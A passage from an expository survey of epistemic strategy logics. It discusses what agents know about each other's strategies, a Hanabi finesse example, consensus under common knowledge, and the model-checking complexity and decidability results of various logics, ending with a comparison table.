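A related oddity arises for agents who do not know a's strategy. Suppose I is empty and b has just watched a choose α. Condition 5 does not require a to have followed a's own strategy in the states b considers possible, so b still considers it possible that a's strategy prescribed β. In a state where it did, a has departed from the strategy and so "knows" every contradiction. Agent b therefore cannot rule out that a knows a contradiction. The semantics of Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues has the same feature. They note that it has "interesting consequences" for nested knowledge operators but do not explore them. One could avoid the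 oddity by admitting only histories in which every agent has followed their assigned strategy.

#### Not knowing that one does not know

*Negative introspection* is the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. It fails even in the two basic examples. If I is empty, b does not know Xp at v1. But condition 2 sets only a minimum for I′, so b considers it possible that the information perspective is {ba}, in which case b does know Xp. So b does not know that it does not know Xp.

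Sierra Miranda and Studer show that negative introspection holds if all strategies are common knowledge. The set I then contains every possible sequence, so I′ cannot contain any more.

A small change to condition 2 would achieve the same for every information perspective. If it also required every sequence in I′ that begins with a to be in I, agents would always know which strategies they know. The states a considers possible would then all agree on these sequences, and from each of these states a would consider the same states possible. The results about Hanabi and consensus below would still hold, since their proofs need only states that meet the stricter condition.

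### A hint in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build a stack of cards for each colour, from rank 1 to rank 5. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. Hints are scarce, but everyone sees every move, so a move can convey more than its literal content.

Sierra Miranda and Studer analyse a standard tactic, the *finesse*, in a simplified version that ignores colours. Player a moves first, then b, then c. Player a sees that b's leftmost card is a 1 and that c has a 2. There are two useful hints:

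- Player a can tell b about the 1. Then b plays it, and the hint has put one card on the table.
- Player a can tell c about the 2. If b infers from this that b must have a 1, b plays it, and c can then play the 2. The same hint has put two cards on the table.

For the second hint to work, b has to work out something that nobody has said. In the model, p means that b has a 1. It is true in the starting state v1 and false in the starting state v4, and b cannot tell these states apart. The actions are α ("tell b about the 1"), β ("tell c about the 2") and γ ("tell b that b has no 1"). Player a's strategy is to choose β in v1 and γ in v4. The actual history is v1, β, v3. The table compares it with the alternatives:

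| Does b have a 1? | a's hint | History | Follows a's strategy? | Fits what b has seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | α, to b | v1, α, v2 | no | no |
| yes | β, to c | v1, β, v3 | yes | yes |
| no | γ, to b | v4, γ, v5 | yes | no |
| no | β, to c | v4, β, v6 | no | yes |

If b knows a's strategy, only the second row remains, so b knows p. The players have a convention that someone who thinks several of their cards could be playable plays the leftmost, so b plays the 1. If b does not know the strategy, the last row also remains possible, because for all b knows, a might give c this hint whatever b holds.

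If b's observations did not include actions, b would have to compare the states v3 and v5, and whether b knew p would depend on what those states record. In v5, b has heard that b has no 1. If the state stored this hint, v5 could look different from v3, and b could still infer p. But if states recorded only who holds which cards, v3 and v5 would look the same to b. The third row would then fit what b has seen, so b would not know p despite knowing a's strategy, and b would learn nothing even from the direct hint α.

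#### Why a must know that b knows

It is not enough that b will understand the hint. Before choosing β, a needs to know that b will understand it, because c's 2 is of no use until there is a 1 on the table. Two information perspectives show the difference:

- If I = {ba, aba}, then K_a X K_b p is true at v1. In every state a considers possible, b knows a's strategy, so b will know p after the hint.
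- If I = {ba}, then X K_b p is true but K_a X K_b p is false. I[a] is empty, so a considers it possible that b does not know the strategy and will miss the point of the hint.

In both cases agent b would play the right card, but agent a can rely on this only in the first. The sets A_a cannot express the second case, because they make it common knowledge who knows whose strategy.

If b observed only cards, a would lose this knowledge too. Whatever each of them knew about a's strategy, b would not know p after the hint, and a could foresee this.

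### Consensus

In the *binary consensus* problem, two agents each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of their starting values. Sierra Miranda and Studer count a value as agreed only if it is common knowledge between them. In their example, one agent starts with 0 and the other with 1, and a reliable exchange of messages has made this common knowledge. Agent a can then choose either the minimum, 0, or the maximum, 1, as the final value. Its strategy is to choose the minimum. Agent b observes neither a's choice nor its result. Let p mean that a has decided on 0.

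Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that p is common knowledge if and only if a's strategy is. In one direction, the argument follows the sequences ba, aba, baba and so on:

1. If ba is missing from I, b does not know a's strategy. It considers it possible that a took the maximum, so K_b p is false.
2. If aba is missing, then ba is missing from I[a]. Agent a therefore considers a state possible in which b does not know the strategy. By step 1, K_b p is false there, so K_a K_b p is false.
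3. If baba is missing, then aba is missing from I[b]. By the same reasoning, K_b K_a K_b p is false, and so on for every longer sequence.

Common knowledge of p requires all these formulas to be true. For instance, if b knows the strategy but a does not know that b does, both agents know that the value is 0, but they have not agreed on it in the required sense.

Conversely, suppose I contains all the sequences. In every state that either agent considers possible, a's strategy is still to take the minimum, a has followed it, and the strategy is still common knowledge. The same is therefore true after any number of steps from one such state to another, so p is true in every reachable state.

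Sierra Miranda and Studer conclude that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies. This conclusion depends on b being unable to observe any trace of a's choice. If b could see the result, p would be common knowledge even with an empty information perspective, since no indistinguishable history would end in a different state. The same would be true if b could see a's action but not the result. Common knowledge of the strategy therefore replaces a public announcement, and is not needed for consensus when there is an announcement.

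In the original example, b observes neither the action nor its result, so restricting b's observations to states loses no information. In the variant where b sees only the action, the restriction would discard everything b learns, because the two final states look the same to b. The agents would then again depend on common knowledge of the strategy.

### Is it realistic to know a whole strategy?

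A strategy in these logics prescribes an action after every possible history. Fijalkow, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Public and Private Affairs in Strategic Reasoning*, point out that whether agents know each other's strategies depends on the application. When engineers build software from several processes, each new process can have access to those already built. But a person working with a robot may not announce their strategy, or even know it themselves.

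Fijalkow and colleagues call the usual semantics of strategy logic "white-box" because it models agents that broadcast their strategies. In a formula that begins "for every strategy x there is a strategy y", the choice of y may depend on the whole of x. The white-box description is compatible with Maubert and Murano's finding that all epistemic versions of the logic use the uninformed semantics, because that finding is about the operator K_a, not the choice of strategies. Fijalkow and colleagues add a "black-box" semantics for agents that keep their strategies private.

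Sierra Miranda and Studer can leave out any unrealistic knowledge, but only one whole strategy at a time, since an agent in their logic knows either all of another's strategy or nothing about it. For the finesse in their own example, b needs to know only that a would not give c the hint if b had no 1. In Huang and van der Meyden's strategy space, a modeller could express this rule by excluding from the set Σ all strategies that break it, provided that b can observe the hint. But Σ is the same for everyone, so the rule would automatically be common knowledge, and a could not fail to know that b knows it.

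One can also replace knowledge with probabilities. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes two classic methods. In *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951, each player treats the frequencies of the other's past actions as the other's strategy. In *rational learning*, from 1993, each player starts with probabilities for the other's possible strategies and updates them while observing the game.

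In the Hanabi example, suppose b initially considers it equally likely that b does or does not have a 1. Suppose b also thinks that a follows the strategy above with probability 0.9 and otherwise gives c the hint whatever b holds. After the hint to c, the probability that b has a 1 is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

That may be reason enough to play the card, but K_b p is false, because b still considers it possible not to have a 1. In a logic of knowledge, an agent who is almost certain of a strategy does not know it.

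### Knowing a strategy that may change

Agents may also change strategies. Every nested ability operator in ATL lets them do so, and the strategy logic of Berthon and colleagues has explicit operators for giving an agent a new strategy and for releasing it from its current one. Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues distinguish two meanings "b knows a's strategy" could then have. Agent b might know only a's current strategy and assume a has followed it from the start, or b might know the whole sequence of strategies a has used.

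These readings give different results in the card example. Suppose the card is black and a's strategy is "always left", so a raises the left hand. Then a switches to Signal, and b learns that this is now a's strategy. On the first reading, b interprets the earlier gesture as a signal and wrongly concludes that the card is red. When a next raises the right hand, no history fits what b has observed, because Signal prescribes the same hand both times. On the second reading, b knows that the first gesture meant nothing and learns from the second that the card is black.

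The second reading requires a record of who followed which strategy at what time. Maubert and Murano's logic already keeps a similar record for observations. Each strategy comes with its own means of observation, so an agent can gain access to hidden data or lose a sensor when it changes strategy. The agent's knowledge depends on everything it has observed by all these means. Maubert and Murano do not keep such a record for strategies, and they leave open how to treat agents that know their own strategy and also change it.

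Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the language so that formulas assign strategies to all agents at once and never replace them later. The restricted language can still express distributed synthesis and the existence of Nash equilibria. Sierra Miranda and Studer's language also has no operator that changes a strategy. In the 2026 version of their paper, they list the extension to full strategy logic as future work and mention first steps in a paper by Luo and Studer, still in preparation.

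The restriction still allows planned changes, because a strategy in both logics can depend on the whole history. For example, "left in the first round, Signal from then on" is a single strategy, and anyone who knows it interprets both gestures correctly. The difficulty remains only for changes that an agent did not plan from the start.

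## What each definition costs to check by computer

The better an agent's memory, the harder it is to check what the agent knows and can do. *Model checking* (deciding by algorithm whether a formula holds in a given model) is fast for ATEL. But it is *undecidable* for agents who have imperfect information and remember everything they have observed, which means that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every model and formula. Many logicians therefore settle for imperfect recall, as Huang and van der Meyden did for the strategy space.

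### Agents without memory

Checking an ATEL formula takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The algorithm starts with the innermost parts of the formula and marks the states where each part is true. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp, it first marks the states where p is true. It then marks every state from which A can force the next state to be a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. Dima and colleagues date the polynomial-time result for ATL with complete information to the 1990s. The knowledge operator adds little running time, because K_a φ is true at a state if φ is true in every state that looks the same to a.

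This method chooses an action for each state separately, so it fails when strategies must be uniform. In Jamroga's card game, player 1 can win from q1 by keeping the card and from q2 by trading it. The method would mark both states, and eventually the state before the deal, although no uniform strategy wins from both q1 and q2. An algorithm must therefore consider whole strategies. With two actions and 20 possible observations, there are more than a million memoryless uniform strategies.

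Checking a given strategy is still easy. One deletes the actions it rules out and checks the remaining paths. Problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find form the class *NP*. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

Model checking for memoryless uniform strategies is complete for the class *Δ2P*, which contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of a procedure that answers NP questions in one step. Some authors call it NP-complete, which is right for a single claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ with no negation in front and no further ability claims inside. Evaluating ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨b⟩⟩Fp, however, requires first finding the states where b has *no* strategy for reaching p. A strategy is itself proof that one exists, but there is no comparably short proof that none exists. The algorithm therefore has to decide the inner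 claim at every state and mark the results before turning to the outer claim, which takes it into Δ2P. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the problem under Δ2P for both objective and subjective ability.

#### Strategies as objects

Logics with explicit strategies are harder to check. A memoryless strategy is a table with one entry per state, so an algorithm can try strategies one at a time, reusing the same space. This may take a very long time but needs only a modest amount of memory. Model checking for SLK, Čermák and colleagues' strategy logic with knowledge, is complete for *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory.

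SLK discards the current strategies whenever it evaluates K_a. The extension by He and colleagues keeps them. It also lets a formula release an agent from its strategy, so that agents outside a coalition can do anything, as in ATL. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete. However, as in Belardinelli's logic, K_a covers states that the current strategies would never have reached, so the agent in the two-room model cannot work out which way it went.

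For the full language of the strategy space, where each agent's strategy is part of the global state, Huang and van der Meyden prove that model checking is *EXPSPACE-complete*: the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the input. They also identify fragments for which polynomial memory is enough, which is no more than linear-time temporal logic needs without any agents:

- One fragment keeps the variables for global states but requires a quantifier over paths directly in front of each temporal operator. It contains the formula for "i knows which strategy j is using".
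- Another drops the variables and allows free combinations of temporal operators. It contains D_{a,σ(a)}, for what a can deduce from its observation and its own strategy, and the translation of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩.

For memoryless agents, the definition of knowledge hardly affects the complexity of model checking. This holds even when agents know their last action, because storing that action in the state makes the model only polynomially larger. Letting an agent in the two-room model know where it is on arrival therefore doesn't move the problem into a higher complexity class.

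### Systems too large to write out

The results so far measure complexity relative to the size of a model that lists every state. Engineers usually describe a system by its variables, and 30 true-or-false variables yield more than a billion states. Model checkers such as MCMAS, on which the tool for SLK builds, read short descriptions of this kind. An algorithm that is fast for the number of states can therefore be far too slow for the length of the description.

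In the same paper, He and colleagues determined how hard the problem is for such *succinct* systems, again for memoryless agents. For ATL with uniform strategies, it is complete for *P^NEXP*. NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which proposed solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. P^NEXP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a procedure for NEXP problems. For SLK, the problem is complete for *AEXP(poly)*, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with polynomially many switches between "there is" and "for all". The lower bound for SLK holds even for formulas without knowledge operators, so the quantifiers over strategies are enough to make the problem this hard.

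The result for ATL corrects an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that the problem was NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the proof. The proof that the problem is at least that hard used a formula about a single step, but checking objective ability over one step needs only polynomial memory. The proof that it is no harder used an algorithm that switches repeatedly between "there is" and "for all", which NEXP does not permit. The class rises from NEXP to P^NEXP, as it does from NP to Δ2P, because a formula can contain several ability claims, some of them negated, and a single guess cannot settle them all.

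Over one step, subjective ability is much harder to check than objective ability. Objective ability depends only on the coalition's present actions, and any available choice of actions is part of some uniform strategy, so imperfect information does not make checking harder. Subjective ability requires one strategy to work in every state that some member considers possible. Other members may have different observations in those states, so one member's choice in one state constrains choices in other states. This requirement alone raises the problem from PSPACE-complete to P^NEXP-complete.

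Remembering the last action adds little to the complexity of checking here too, because an agent's private variables can store a copy of it. This lengthens the description only slightly, even though the number of states may multiply.

### Two agents who remember

With perfect recall, a strategy is no longer a finite table, because state traces can be arbitrarily long. The problem is still manageable for a single agent with imperfect information, because an algorithm can track the set of states the agent considers possible, and a model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. Berthon and colleagues cite John Reif's result that, in games where one player tries to reach a target against another, deciding whether the player can win takes polynomial time with perfect information and is complete for exponential time without it.

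With imperfect information and perfect recall, model checking for ATL is undecidable when two cooperating agents see different things. Alur and colleagues had announced that this version of ATL was undecidable, citing unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis, but *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof. The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reads and writes symbols, and changes its internal state according to fixed rules. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt.

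Dima and Ţiplea turn each Turing machine into a game structure with three agents. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true in the structure's initial state exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, never halts. An algorithm that checked this one formula in every model would therefore solve the halting problem.

In this game, agent 3's choices determine which place on the tape a play represents. Each cell has its own play, and so does the gap to its right. At regular intervals, the plays read side by side give the contents of the machine's tape at one stage of its computation.

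A play for cell i passes through a state "gen" i times and a state "tr" i − 1 times. A play for the gap after cell i passes through both states i times. Agent 1 can recognise only gen and agent 2 only tr, so agent 1 cannot tell cell i from the gap after it, and agent 2 cannot tell that gap from cell i + 1.

Suppose the head is on cell i and the machine's rules move it to the right:

1. In the play for cell i, agent 1 must perform the action that stands for this move. Any other action leads to an error state, where "ok" is false.
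2. Agent 1 cannot tell the play for the gap from this one, so it performs the same action there. The gap now records the move.
3. In the next step, agent 2 must perform the matching action in the gap to avoid an error. It cannot tell the gap from cell i + 1, so it does the same there, and cell i + 1 now contains the head.

For moves to the left, the agents exchange roles. If the machine halts, every remaining action leads to the error state. So agents 1 and 2 can keep "ok" true forever exactly when the machine runs forever. Their strategies only require each agent to simulate the machine step by step. Dima and Ţiplea attribute the difficulty to how the two observation relations interact.

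These relations compare only states. Letting agents remember their own actions as well would not help, because with deterministic strategies this memory does not change what a coalition can achieve from the start. Seeing agent 3's actions would help, because agents 1 and 2 would then know which play they were in and would no longer have to copy an action from one place on the tape to the next.

Knowledge under perfect recall is hard to check by computer even without strategies. Belardinelli and colleagues report that linear-time temporal logic with K_a is decidable but *non-elementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. To evaluate K_a, an algorithm tracks a set of possible states. For K_b K_a, it must also track what b considers possible about that set, so each extra level of nesting can add an exponential. Adding common knowledge makes the problem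 undecidable.

### When everyone sees every move

One way to restore decidability is to require public actions, so that different joint actions always lead to states that every agent can tell apart. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking is then *2EXPTIME-complete*, which means the running time is bounded by an exponential of an exponential. The result covers ATL* with individual, distributed and common knowledge, and model checking is no harder here than for ATL* without knowledge operators under perfect information.

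The proof uses the fact that, in such a model, the initial state and the sequence of joint actions determine the whole history, and two histories can look alike to an agent only if their joint actions are the same. An agent's uncertainty therefore comes only from the initial state. If there are five possible initial states, an agent never has to consider more than five histories, however long the game has lasted. An algorithm can read the joint actions one at a time and track where each initial state would have led, but this works only if no action is private.

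### When agents form a hierarchy

Another approach is to rank observations. Berthon and colleagues call a formula and a model together a *hierarchical instance* if each strategy introduced deeper in the formula rests on at least as much information as the strategies introduced further out. A typical case is an agent who gains access to successively higher security levels. The condition fails for a controller that loses a sensor and has to switch to a new strategy, because the new strategy rests on less information.

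Model checking for their strategy logic is decidable on hierarchical instances. Its complexity depends on the formula's *simulation depth*, which measures how strategy quantifiers and other operators are nested. For formulas of simulation depth at most k, the problem is complete for (k+1)-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials.

In this logic, agents remember only states. If they also remember their own actions, the hierarchy can break, because the better-informed agent would then have to see the other's actions too. Suppose b handles the box that may contain a silent alarm, while a has sensors that reveal every state, so a's information about states includes b's. If the box is empty, shaking it does not change the state, so b knows whether it has shaken the box but a does not, and neither agent's total information includes the other's.

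Leaving the actions out avoids the problem for some questions. If the formula is only about what a coalition can achieve from the start with deterministic strategies, the answer is the same either way, and the smaller model may still be hierarchical. The actions can't be left out for claims about what agents know later on.

Maubert and Murano show that strategy logic with the knowledge operator K_a remains decidable on hierarchical instances, provided that formulas inside K_a do not refer to strategies chosen outside it. This result holds for the uninformed semantics, where K_a takes no account of the strategies in use. Under the informed semantics, agents reason from one another's strategies, which lets them communicate by a prearranged code. Computing programs that meet a specification about time and knowledge is then undecidable, even in hierarchical systems.

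### When coalitions pool what they know

Dima and colleagues restore decidability by letting the members of a coalition act on their distributed knowledge. In the Turing machine game, agents 1 and 2 could then together recognise both gen and tr, and would know at once which place on the tape they were dealing with. An algorithm can treat such a coalition as a single player and track the states that fit everything its members have observed and done. The goal may come true at different times in histories that look alike, so the algorithm must also track in which of these states the coalition has yet to reach the goal. According to Belardinelli and colleagues, this approach has non-elementary complexity.

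Here histories include the coalition's own actions, but members need not see what outsiders do. Dima and colleagues imagine a *virtual supervisor* who collects the members' observations and sends back only instructions. If members shared their observations directly, each would keep the information and could use it later in a different coalition.

An instruction can also reveal information. Suppose Alice sees that a safe needs the red button, and the supervisor tells Bob to press red. If Bob knew the supervisor's strategy, he could infer what Alice saw. In this logic he does not know the strategy, because K_a covers all histories that look alike to agent a, whether or not they follow it.

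### When formulas look only a few steps ahead

The logic of Sierra Miranda and Studer combines perfect recall, observed actions and knowledge of strategies, yet model checking is decidable for formulas without common knowledge because the only temporal operator is X. A formula with m nested X operators depends only on the next m steps, so only finitely many histories matter. They prove a similar limit for the information perspective, which records who knows whose strategy. With k nested knowledge operators, only sequences of at most k + 2 agents matter. In the Hanabi example, checking K_a X K_b p requires considering one further step and sequences of up to four agents.

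Common knowledge removes the limit on sequences, and it is an open question whether model checking is still decidable. If the operator U were added as well, the known undecidability result for common knowledge with perfect recall would apply. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that an algorithm exists but do not give its running time.

### The results side by side

In the table, "no" in the third column means that agents can tell actions apart only by their effects on the state.

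| Logic | What agents remember | Do they observe actions? | Model checking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEL | for knowledge, nothing; for strategies, all states | no | polynomial time | Ågotnes |
| ATL, uniform strategies | nothing | no | Δ2P-complete | He and colleagues |
| SLK | nothing | no | PSPACE-complete | He and colleagues |
| strategy space, two fragments | nothing | no, unless the model makes them observable | in PSPACE | Huang and van der Meyden |
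| strategy space, full language | nothing | no, unless the model makes them observable | EXPSPACE-complete | Huang and van der Meyden |
| ATL, succinct systems | nothing | no | P^NEXP-complete | He and colleagues |
| SLK, succinct systems | nothing | no | AEXP(poly)-complete | He and colleagues |
| ATL, imperfect information | all observed states | no | undecidable | Dima and Ţiplea |
| ATL* with knowledge, public actions | all observed states | yes, everyone's | 2EXPTIME-complete | Belardinelli and colleagues |
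| strategy logic, hierarchical instances | all observed states | no | (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete | Berthon and colleagues |
| the same with uninformed knowledge | all observed states | no | decidable | Maubert and Murano |
| ATL with pooled knowledge | all observed states and the coalition's actions | yes, the coalition's own | decidable | Dima and colleagues |
| information perspectives, only X, no common knowledge | all observed states and actions | yes, as far as the model allows | decidable | Sierra Miranda and Studer |
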